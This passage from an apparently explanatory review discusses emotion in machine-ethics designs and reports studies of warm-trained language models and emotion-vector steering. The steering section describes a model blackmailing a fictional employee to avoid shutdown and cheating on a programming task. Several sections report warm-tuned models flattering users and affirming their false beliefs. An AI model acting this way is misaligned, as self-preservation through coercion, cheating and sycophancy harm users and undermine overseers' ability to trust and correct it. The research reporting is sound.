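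Each of these programs weakens every time it gets attention, and the timer runs for slightly less time after each restart. This prevents endless indecision, but it also means that a strong desire, raised repeatedly, will eventually defeat a weak objection, even if the objection is correct. The rule against stealing has no special authority. It comes up because the employee's memory links "copying" to "stealing", and it has to compete with everything else.

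A rule that comes up often can become a habit. In LIDA, a rule against copying software without a licence would gradually become linked to negative feelings, until the idea of copying software this way no longer came up. This is a plausible account of how people come to feel that something is wrong without reasoning it through, and a machine that learned this way would make ordinary moral decisions quickly. But prejudice can develop the same way. Wallach and colleagues warn that an agent may automatically come to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its own group, and that deliberate reasoning then has to correct them.

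They call LIDA "morally neutral" and accept that it might act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs. They also leave open whether a positive or negative number can carry "the full import of the feeling" in a machine with no bodily response. Only parts of LIDA were running in 2010. An earlier version had found new postings for American sailors, but nobody had tested the complete design on moral decisions.

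### Arkin's guilty robot

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology took a more cautious approach. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes two components for armed robots, only one of which involves emotion.

The component without emotion is the *ethical governor*, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking a target near a cultural landmark. Any violation blocks the shot. If there is none, the governor checks whether the robot's orders require it to fire. If they do, it looks for the combination of weapon, aim and firing pattern that is most likely to stop the target with the least harm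 to everyone else. If even the best combination would do disproportionate harm, the robot does not fire.

The governor can prevent only the harms that somebody foresaw. The *ethical adaptor* deals with what happens afterwards. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, built a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. It works in four steps:

1. The robot estimates how much damage a strike will do.
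2. After the strike, it compares this estimate with the actual damage.
3. If the damage is unexpectedly high, its guilt rises, according to a formula based on a psychological model of human guilt.
4. As guilt rises, the robot loses access to more and more of its weapons.

If a robot fires at a truck and also destroys the house next to it, it might lose the use of its missiles but keep a lighter weapon. If that weapon also does more damage than expected, the robot might lose it too. The robot doesn't have to identify the cause, which could be an outdated map or faulty sensors. Losing weapons limits the damage it can do while people find out what went wrong.

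Guilt in Arkin's robot has a safer role than emotion in Moral Coppélia, where a strong emotion can outweigh the morality score. Guilt only removes options, so too much of it is more likely to make the robot useless than dangerous.

This guilt is also much narrower than the human kind. A robot that correctly predicted a strike would kill ten civilians would register no guilt, because the damage would match its estimate. The governor would have to stop the strike. A guilty person may also apologise, try to repair the damage and think about what to do differently. The Gradient's "machine guilt" would at least make a robot revise its assessment of the situation, whereas the adaptor mainly makes it more restrained.

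Arkin's robot would behave in exactly the same way if its "guilt" variable were called "excess damage". The name might still be useful, because Arkin's group drew on the psychology of guilt for the idea that a robot should become more careful after doing harm, and for a formula for how much. But the name could also mislead people into thinking that the robot is sorry.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend this work to compassion, empathy and remorse, especially for robots that look after children or old people. The same design might not work as well in care robots. An armed robot that does nothing is usually safer than one that fires by mistake. But if a care robot dropped a patient while lifting her and then lost its permission to lift, the next patient who fell might have to lie on the floor until a human came. A care robot's guilt would need to make it more careful or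 more willing to ask for help, not just less active.

The guilt in Arkin and Ulam's design also depends on standards that somebody else has chosen. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* argues that a design like Arkin's falls short of moral autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent would need motivations of its own from which to judge events. This limit may be an advantage in a weapon, since few people would want an armed robot to develop its own view of which damage matters.

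### Values that start in the robot's own body

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), a group of cognitive scientists and roboticists, have proposed giving robots such motivations. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, they argue that a robot's morality should grow out of its own body and experience. They reject rules like Asimov's because, to follow them, a robot would need to understand them fully, reason perfectly and always perceive its situation correctly.

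Their robot would start with something like a physiology, with internal variables that it has to keep within limits and simulated hormones that affect its behaviour. These would make some things good or bad *for the robot*. As a simple precedent, Li and colleagues describe humanoid robots that become more cautious and save energy as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed them to be anxious. Damasio and Man's proposal for machines that monitor their own "health" starts from a similar idea.

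Balkenius and colleagues use observation to extend a robot's concern from its own needs, such as battery charge, to other people. In their main example, a robot sees one person hit another and hears the victim cry out. It maps this reaction onto its own scale of good and bad, works out who caused it, and lowers the value it gives to hitting. This way, the robot learns something about how to treat people without hitting anyone or reading a rule.

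The emotions behind this have four dimensions. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad. Frustration is what follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief is what follows when the bad thing doesn't. The robot can combine them into one value:

Value = hope + relief − fear − frustration

After an event, the value of its new emotional state depends on the difference between what happened and what it expected:

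New value = value of the outcome − value of the expected outcome

Suppose the robot straightens a patient's pillow and expects him to be pleased (a value of 0.5), but he winces (−0.4). Subtracting the expected value from the actual one gives a new value of −0.9 (again, these numbers are only illustrative). The robot would probably be gentler next time, or leave the pillow alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, uses a very similar calculation, so engineers already know how to connect the result to behaviour.

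Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the expectation of social punishment, and pride as the expectation of praise. This is simple enough to program, but it means a robot would be ashamed of whatever the people around it disapproved of. If it worked on a ward where the staff routinely ignored confused patients, it could learn to ignore them too without shame. Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's morality would depend on where it spent its "formative years".

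A robot that learns from reactions may learn the wrong lesson. Because injections hurt, it might learn to stop giving them. If patients' distress lowers its own value, it could raise that value by avoiding distressed patients, as some people do. Balkenius and colleagues notice a related problem in their example, where a robot might come to value the victim less because she gets hit.

The proposal also includes other abilities that could help with these problems. The robot would learn what its actions lead to, not just whether they go well, so it might connect the painful injection with the patient's later recovery. It would also work out other people's goals from their behaviour. If a patient kept reaching for a glass, the robot would infer that he wanted it and could move it closer. Both abilities are forms of cognitive competence, so even this proposal, which makes emotion central to moral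 behaviour, depends on much more than emotion.

The proposal is an outline, and the robot it describes has no language. Balkenius and colleagues admit that the robot would have trouble understanding why some people think flying a flag upside down is terrible. But they expect it to recognise the situations it has learned about, whereas a robot with abstract rules may be unable to identify when they apply. That was a serious advantage in 2016. Language models have since made this advantage less important, because they can usually explain what is wrong with an upside-down flag even though they have never had a body.

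### A recent adviser without emotions

Many of the small programs in LIDA were meant to do things that a language model can now do when prompted, such as raise an objection or recall a relevant rule. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) built their system, CREA, out of language models. They mention LIDA as an earlier attempt to combine emotion and reason, and say that it lacked a way to stage a debate between conflicting ethical perspectives.

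CREA advises on a dilemma in up to 20 steps, divided among several agents (language models with particular jobs). One agent makes an intuitive judgment and checks it against ethical principles. If the judgment fits the principles, the system goes almost straight to its advice. If they conflict, another agent looks for alternatives and scores the reasons for and against each. A third adopts a judgment if the reasons for it outscore the reasons against by at least 30 points, and otherwise makes further adjustments. A fourth reviews the result. In the fuller versions, five language models from different companies each produce a response at certain steps, and one of them combines the responses into a single analysis.

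This resembles the argument about Photoshop but ends differently. LIDA acts when no objection has been raised for long enough, while CREA compares the strength of the reasons, so impatience can't settle the matter there. However, none of CREA's agents is assigned to simulate an emotion. CREA starts from an intuition, which in a person might be a feeling but here is just a language model's quick answer. The user also types in the dilemma, so CREA doesn't have to notice one.

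Kim and Ahn compared four versions of CREA on 20 dilemmas, running each version 500 times. The most elaborate version's advice scored 0.21 points higher for justification, on a five-point scale, than advice from a single model that carried out all the steps. It also scored slightly higher for consistency and for fit with ethical principles. It scored 0.47 points lower for following the procedure properly, but this comparison is unfair because the scorers saw all of the single model's steps together and the other versions' steps one at a time. The average of all four measures showed no reliable difference.

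The scorers were the same five language models that produced the advice. Models trained on similar text may miss the same problems, so their scores are weak evidence that the advice is good. In an earlier study of the 20-step procedure, five human experts scored how well the models had followed it and gave an average of 3.85 out of 5, while the models' own average was 4.25.

CREA suggests that an advanced moral adviser doesn't need a separate emotional component to produce advice that looks reasonable. It is weaker evidence about robots that have to act, because CREA has plenty of time and doesn't have to watch a ward, conditions in which functional emotions seem least useful. Researchers have continued to develop emotional components, but mostly for other purposes. In one system that Li and colleagues describe, for instance, emotional labels on a language model's memories made it better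 at staying in character.

### Did anyone test whether people accept these machines?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the public accepts any of these five designs. The 153 people in the study of criminal choices described themselves and did not judge the program. Arkin reports results only from simulations. Balkenius and colleagues hope the public will fully trust intrinsically moral robots, and write that fear of artificial intelligence will fade only when it is intrinsically moral, but they offer no evidence about what the public thinks. Kim and Ahn say user tests are still needed to find out whether CREA helps people with their own moral judgment.

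These designs therefore show only that engineers can make something like emotion influence a decision, not that adding emotional and cognitive abilities would make people more willing to accept moral machines. People may not notice this influence, because neither the guilt in Arkin's robot nor the emotional term in Moral Coppélia is visible from outside. Li and colleagues argue that emotional variables improve trust only if users can observe them, for instance because the machine reports them when it makes a decision and behaves consistently with them. If a robot told a patient's family that it had become more cautious because an earlier decision had hurt someone, they might be reassured, or they might question why it was still in use.

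Pontier and Hoorn were not sure that ordinary people would agree with their program's decisions. They suspected that most people might want a carer to question the religious man's refusal, which the ethicists and the program accept. If so, giving the answer that experts consider right could make a program less popular.

They also point out that people in different jobs can react very differently to the same machine. Staff on a postnatal ward loved a hospital robot called TUG, but staff on a cancer ward found it rude and annoying, and some kicked it.

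## What happens when language models are trained to be warm and empathetic?

Language models sound emotional even though nobody built an emotional component into them. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing, much of it by or about people with feelings. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar, et al., 2026) points out that keeping track of those feelings helps with prediction, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and the model uses what it has learned about people to fill in the role. It may therefore express concern or enthusiasm even if nobody trained it to.

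Developers can also shape the tone on purpose, most simply by giving the model a written instruction before the conversation starts. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on example replies in the style they want, or reward it for replies that people rate highly. Li and colleagues warn that optimising for average ratings tends to produce the same "helpful assistant" manner for everyone.

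### The cost of a warmer tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's tone also changes what it tells people. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models of very different sizes on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer. "Warmth" covered expressions of empathy, informal language, words like "we", and *validating* language, which tells people that their feelings or views make sense.

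The original and warm versions answered four sets of questions, on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions made more errors on all four, by between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract. But the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, so the number of errors rose by about 60% on average. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) uses the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

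The researchers also added remarks to the questions, for example that the user felt down or believed a particular wrong answer.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
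| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows may not mean much.)

Researchers call undue agreement with a user *sycophancy*. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

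### Is the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended change, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

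In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same conversations but rewrote the replies to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported this check for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training process caused the warm models' extra errors. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

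They didn't try fine-tuning on replies with no change of tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) did, using 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. Models trained on the unaltered replies often declined at least as much as models trained on warm ones. One model's score on a mathematics test fell from 82% to 55% with the unaltered replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between long, rambling training conversations and short test questions.

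This explanation fits Shi and colleagues' models better than Ibrahim and colleagues' models, which mostly kept their mathematical ability and did not get worse after cold training. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and fine-tuned only small models, which may be easier to damage. Their result is a good reason to include a neutral comparison in future studies, but it doesn't show that warmth was harmless in the earlier study.

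For a cleaner comparison, Shi and colleagues ran a second experiment. They collected 4,803 training questions similar to those in their tests and had GPT-4o answer each in two ways. One set of answers was warm throughout. In the other, the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The honesty test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states without that pressure.

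| Model | Training | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 74% | 66% | 50% |
| | Always warm | 74% | 66% | 27% |
| | Tone suited to task | 71% | 67% | 42% |
| Qwen | None | 82% | 54% | 31% |
| | Always warm | 80% | 51% | 22% |
| | Tone suited to task | 78% | 57% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | None | 73% | 49% | 68% |
| | Always warm | 73% | 49% | 55% |
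| | Tone suited to task | 73% | 45% | 62% |

With better-matched questions, constant warmth reduced the models' factual accuracy little or not at all, but all three became less honest. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the always-warm version scored lowest for every model. The models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to state it, which also seems true in Ibrahim and colleagues' results. Varying the tone restored some of the honesty, and made Qwen more honest than it was with no extra training.

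None of this training reduced sycophancy much. On a separate forced-choice test, every version in the table still gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. The always-warm versions were usually more empathetic than the originals, but the versions with varied tone were not consistently so. When Shi and colleagues rewarded another model directly for empathy, it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. They tried this with only one model and one training run.

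Instructions gave more encouraging results on accuracy. GPT-4o-mini answered 73% of general-knowledge questions correctly with a plain instruction and 62% when told to always be warm. It scored highest when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. But it remained sycophantic at least 89% of the time under every instruction.

A user's distress doesn't always make a model more agreeable. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after questions, and found that honesty rose in all six models they tested, including the always-warm ones. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. The ordinary Llama model sometimes responded to an upset person's medical question by directing them to crisis services without answering it, which is a different failure from flattery.

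### Comfort in place of help

A reply can be accurate and still fail someone if it contains only comfort. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement. They imagine a user who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that shows goal displacement tells the user to take time to process the news and lean on friends, but never mentions applying for unemployment benefits.

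Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. To score a reply, they mentally deleted every purely supportive sentence and asked whether the rest would still help. This test penalises warmth only when it takes the place of an answer.

In scenarios where an awkward fact stood in the way of what the user wanted, Llama 3 8B gave displaced replies 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o 17.0%. The newer GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models never did. Even those models are no longer the newest, so this failure may now be rare in the best systems. It could still be common in small, cheap models, which a company might well choose for a companion app.

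Some models made the opposite mistake. When users wanted only comfort, Mistral 7B offered unwanted solutions 41.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 22.9%, although DeepSeek-V3 never gave displaced replies in the other scenarios. A habitually warm model may therefore still fail to recognise when someone needs warmth.

Giving practical help doesn't prevent flattery. In one set of 80 replies to complicated requests, human raters judged 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, and only 3 were both. A reply can set out every step of a plan and still praise it when it should have questioned it. Ariel and Laban also stress that their test doesn't check whether the advice is correct.

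Further training can reduce displacement. Ariel and Laban compared the open model OLMo-2 at successive stages of training. In scenarios with both distress and an awkward fact, 52.3% of replies were displaced both before and after the model learned from example replies. The figure fell to 13.8% once the model had also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. Such comparisons can therefore teach a model to be more useful, although they may also reward flattery if the judges like being agreed with.

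### Finding emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers in these experiments change what a model says and infer what has happened inside it. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined the inside of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more directly. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left a pattern of activity, or *vector*, for each emotion.

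The vectors seem to respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking some Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity, or subtracted them, while it worked. This is called steering. One test was the story about Kyle, whom an AI can blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model blackmailed him 72% of the time with more of the "desperate" vector, and never with more "calm". Without steering the rate was 22%, according to Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*

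Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Nervousness may have partly served as a conscience. Extreme anger made blackmail less common, but only because the model told the whole company about Kyle's affair and so lost its leverage.

Steering the model toward the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from these vectors made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that they were remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses, and proposed a way to test the idea. When steered toward "loving", it told them not to fear their "gift". When steered strongly away from "calm", it swore at them and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

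So calm kept the model from blackmailing Kyle but made it more likely to flatter people. An engineer who turned up one pleasant emotion to improve a model's conduct would probably make some other behavior worse. Pontier and colleagues chose how much weight emotion had in Moral Coppélia, but a language model acquires its emotional tendencies from training, and its developers have to discover them afterwards.

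Other studies have found similar patterns. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models from five families and reports that steering changed behaviour at every size, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know how the researchers had steered a model all agreed that its tone had shifted in the intended direction. But steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, so the method can make a model's output incoherent as well as change its tone.

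### Are these functional emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions. They don't claim that it feels anything, and their method couldn't show that it did. Steering shows that a pattern affects behaviour, but the pattern could do so whether or not the model experiences anything. The same patterns also become active when the model reads about a frightened user or writes a frightened character in a story, and that isn't evidence that the model is frightened.

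*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also questions the claim that models have functional emotions. Any concept that helps a model predict text can influence the text it produces, so steering a model with the concept of fear might change its output without the model having even a functional kind of fear. Better evidence would be a state that depends on what has happened to the system itself, not only on how people write about emotions.

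Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion must both interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how a mind works in response, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. Claude's vectors seem to do some of the interpreting, but they see no such reorganisation and conclude that the model has learned to represent emotion concepts. They also find the vectors suspiciously consistent, because brain research has found that the same human emotion looks different from one occasion to the next.

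The consistency is weak evidence, because averaging over 1,200 stories would hide most of the variation between occasions. The lack of reorganisation is harder to answer. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no lasting emotional state in the model. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. The care robot's "worry" about a weakening patient would be more like an emotion in this respect, because it lasts.

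The steering results are good evidence that Claude has functional emotions under the broad definition, which only requires that a state guide behaviour as an emotion would. Goldenberg and Gross require more. For a developer who wants to prevent blackmail or flattery, how these states influence behaviour matters more than whether they are called emotions.

The model's words are a poor guide to these states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind expressive language, much as people see faces in clouds. Readers can also miss a state that the text doesn't express. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, extra "desperate" activity led the model to cheat on a programming task, but nothing it wrote sounded desperate.

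### Advice for someone who is wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did especially badly when a user was sad or held a false belief. This matters for moral advice because people who want it are often upset, and many have already settled on an answer that suits them. The main tests used questions with clear right answers, which many moral questions lack, but the researchers also report early evidence that warm models are too quick to affirm users who ask for personal advice.

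Suppose the daughter who wants to hide her father's cancer diagnosis from him asks a language model for advice. She says she is exhausted and heartbroken, and that lying to him is surely the kindest thing to do. A soothing adviser might tell her that she is a loving daughter and should trust her instincts. A better one could agree that she is loving, then say that her father has asked about his scan and is entitled to the answer. She might follow either piece of advice if she is as easily influenced as Landes and colleagues' participants.

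The better adviser is also the more emotionally competent one, because emotional competence includes responding *appropriately* to emotions. Ibrahim and colleagues' training made every reply warmer, whatever the user needed, and also taught the models to validate people. It improved how the models expressed emotion but didn't teach them when to hold back. The downside therefore seems to come mainly from how developers have trained warmth, not from emotional competence itself.

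Some direct evidence suggests that care and frankness can go together. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message in which a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were very active before and after the model's training as an assistant. But the reply from before that training expressed honor at the user's trust before raising any concern, while the reply from after it directly called the isolation a warning sign.

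Still, making a model warmer without losing accuracy takes deliberate work. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to trade accuracy for warmth from human conversations, in which people often soften the truth to keep the peace, or from raters who prefer a warm answer to a correct one. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but nobody yet knows how well these approaches would work.

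OpenAI, which has said it wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints about flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the emotional profile of a "trusted advisor", who pushes back honestly but warmly. They warn against simply punishing a model for showing negative emotions, since it might learn to hide them and become more secretive in general. Developers use ratings to train their models, and people may give a trusted advisor lower ratings when it corrects them.

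## Does a machine that seems to feel win more acceptance?

Someone can enjoy a warm reply from a machine without wanting it to decide whether a child has an operation. Bigman and Gray asked about such a decision in their Study 8. The 240 participants read about Jason's risky spinal operation, learned that a machine called HealthComp would decide whether to go ahead, and listened to a recording of it speaking. Some heard an expressionless computer voice say it had no emotions, while others heard an expressive voice say it could feel emotions.

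The expressive recording clearly raised ratings of HealthComp's experience, from 1.14 to 1.95 on the five-point scale. HealthComp still scored far below Dr. Jones, who was rated 4.03 in the version of the story where the operation succeeds. Ratings of how permissible it was for HealthComp to decide rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Judging by the published statistics, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.4. Even a gain of that size would close only about half of the gap between HealthComp and Dr. Jones in Studies 3 and 6.

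### Did two effects cancel out?

Bigman and Gray suspect that the expressive recording both helped and hurt HealthComp. They again used mediation analysis to break down the small rise in permissibility, which was 0.14 points on the five-point scale. HealthComp gained about 0.32 points because it seemed better at thinking and 0.24 because it seemed more able to feel, but it lost 0.42 for reasons that neither rating captured.

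The gain from seeming better at thinking is a little surprising, since the recordings were meant to differ in emotion. Perhaps a machine that speaks expressively also seems more intelligent. If so, part of the benefit of an emotional voice may come from seeming intelligent rather than from seeming to feel.

Bigman and Gray suggest that the *uncanny valley* caused the loss. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and seem creepy. On a graph of liking against human likeness, the line drops into a valley at that point, then rises again for real people. The idea is mostly about appearance, but Bigman and Gray cite research in which machines that seemed able to feel also unnerved people.

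This explanation is a conjecture, because their article reports no measure of how unsettling participants found the recording. Some may instead have disliked it because they thought HealthComp was lying about its feelings. Others may have believed it and worried that an emotional computer would make a worse decision about surgery. The voice and the claim to feel also changed together, so we can't tell which people objected to.

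There may also have been no loss. The three parts must add up to 0.14, so if the two gains are overestimated, the remainder will be too low. The gains would be overestimated if people who already approved of HealthComp rated its mind more generously, as several other studies suggest people do. In that case, the recording might have had almost no effect on permissibility in either direction.

### Creepy robots and moral decisions

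Other experiments offer some support for the idea that creepiness affects moral judgment. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* follows up earlier work by Laakasuo's group, in which people saw a picture of a decision-maker's face beside a moral dilemma. They judged the same decisions less moral when an eerily human-looking robot made them than when a man or a plain robot did. It made no difference whether the robot had sacrificed someone to save others or refused to.

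In the follow-up, each of the 624 participants saw a full-body photograph of either a man or one of four robots, and read how he or it had responded to five dilemmas, including the footbridge. People judged a decision to sacrifice someone less moral when it came from one of the two creepiest robots than when it came from the man or a more likeable robot. But they approved more of a refusal when it came from a creepy robot. Appearance made no reliable difference when both kinds of decision were averaged.

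Adjusting for how creepy people found each decision-maker removed the disadvantage for sacrifices, but not the advantage for refusals. Adjusting for how much mind people saw in it changed little. The robot that accounted for much of the effect was plainly mechanical, and people found it less creepy than a very lifelike android. So the results don't fit the simple idea that a robot loses moral approval because it looks almost human.

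Participants' expectations may explain more. Before reading the dilemmas, they rated how moral each decision-maker looked, and the android came last. The two creepy robots then exceeded expectations by the widest margin when they refused to sacrifice anyone. A patient wary of a strange-looking care robot might be pleasantly surprised when it shows restraint, but have his fears confirmed when it does something drastic.

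A second experiment, with 221 visitors to a Finnish library, found no effect. It used computer-generated faces that ranged from human to robot, and earlier research had not shown that people find these faces uncanny. The moral version of the uncanny valley may therefore depend on realistic images, or it may be hard to replicate.

These robot experiments make Bigman and Gray's conjecture a little more plausible, but HealthComp had no face or body. Participants also judged decisions the robots had already made, not whether robots should make such decisions.

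### Is it better to seem to think or to feel?

The expressive HealthComp seemed better at both thinking and feeling. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* reports an experiment that varied the two independently. In it, 625 people in the United Kingdom read about Alice, who was either a human or a machine. When Alice was a machine, the researchers changed a few words in her description so that she seemed capable or incapable of planning and acting, and capable or incapable of feeling.

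Participants then read nine short stories about things Alice had done. In one, she digs up a grave with an excavator because she doesn't know it is there. In another, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. In a third, she consistently gives women lower pay rises. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was, and the researchers worked out how the first two ratings predicted the third:

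Wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention + constant

If *a* is large, people condemn harm even when it is accidental. If *c* is large, harm adds more to their judgment of wrongness when it is deliberate. The table applies the study's simplified equations to two extreme cases, with wrongness ranging from 0 to about 1.

| Who Alice was | Severe harm, purely accidental | Severe harm, fully intentional |
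|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| A machine with little capacity to plan and act | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| A machine with a high capacity to plan and act | 0.41 | 0.95 |

People were much harder on the low-agency machine than on the human for an accident, and somewhat easier on it for deliberate harm. With the high-agency machine, both differences almost disappeared. (The last column is less certain, because participants saw most of the actions as largely unintentional.)

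Describing the machine as able to feel had no effect that appeared in both versions of the analysis. In one version, people put slightly more weight on harm when the machine could feel, which made their judgments less like their judgments of humans. Feeling may still matter. The researchers point out that all nine stories were about actions, for which the capacity to plan may matter most, and that guilt, regret or remorse might matter more than a general ability to feel. For example, if the care robot accidentally injured a patient, his family might well want to see some regret.

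"Agency" also had a more moral meaning in this study than in Bigman and Gray's. The study checked whether its descriptions had worked by asking whether Alice could restrain herself, remember things and tell right from wrong. So the result may mean that people treat a machine more like a person if they think it understands what it is doing, an ability close to cognitive competence.

However, people can judge a machine like a human without accepting it. They forgive the high-agency machine more for its accidents but also condemn it more for what it does on purpose. A company whose care robot deliberately made an unpopular choice could be worse off if people believed the robot had understood the choice.

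### What makes a language model seem moral?

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, 94% of them aged 18 to 23, to find which qualities go with seeing a chatbot as moral. Participants imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about personal dilemmas, for instance a conflict between their religion and something they wanted to do. They then rated how lifelike, human-like, likeable and intelligent such chatbots are, how far they act on intentions of their own (agency), and how well they can tell right from wrong (morality).

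The table shows how strongly each rating was associated with agency and morality after accounting for the other ratings. A value of 0.20 means people who were one standard deviation higher on the first rating tended to be 0.20 standard deviations higher on the second.

| Rating of the chatbot | Link with agency | Link with morality |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike | 0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Human-like | 0.15 | 0.01 (not significant) |
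| Likeable | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Intelligent | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Has agency | – | 0.28 |

A chatbot that seems alive or human-like may look more moral because people think it has a will of its own, but a likeable or intelligent chatbot may look more moral even without that belief. Liew and colleagues mention a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. A pleasant manner could therefore make a chatbot seem wiser about right and wrong than it is.

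The survey can't show that any of these qualities causes the others, because all the ratings came from the same people at the same time. Someone enthusiastic about chatbots will tend to rate them highly on everything. Liew and colleagues also left out perceived experience, reasoning that people see very little of it in language models, so the survey can't show whether a chatbot would seem more moral if people thought it could feel. The closest quality it measured was seeming lifelike, which had an indirect link to morality, through agency, of only 0.09.

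Researchers have also tested the effect of a human-like body, using Delphi, a program trained to answer moral questions. Some participants questioned Delphi through a human-like robot and others through a web page. They gave both versions high scores for moral competence and morality, so Delphi evidently didn't need a body to make a good impression. Both versions, however, gave verdicts without justifying them. Participants considered Delphi trustworthy but hesitated to rely on such a system in future.

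That hesitation is a reason not to treat trust as a measure of acceptance. Liew and colleagues' respondents showed roughly the opposite pattern. Only about 20% were confident or very confident in AI chatbots, but 54% used them for personal advice.

### Compassion from a machine

People rate machines much more favorably when judging the comfort they offer. For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from humans. Across four experiments, they asked 556 people to compare the replies.

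The researchers compared the AI's replies with those of people who seemed likely to write compassionately. For the first two experiments, ten people wrote replies, and the researchers used those of the five who seemed most compassionate. For the last two, the replies came from five volunteers at a crisis helpline in Toronto. In the first experiment, where nobody knew who had written what, the AI's replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the humans' scored 3.50.

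The second and third experiments tested what happens when people know the source. Half the participants saw labels and half didn't.

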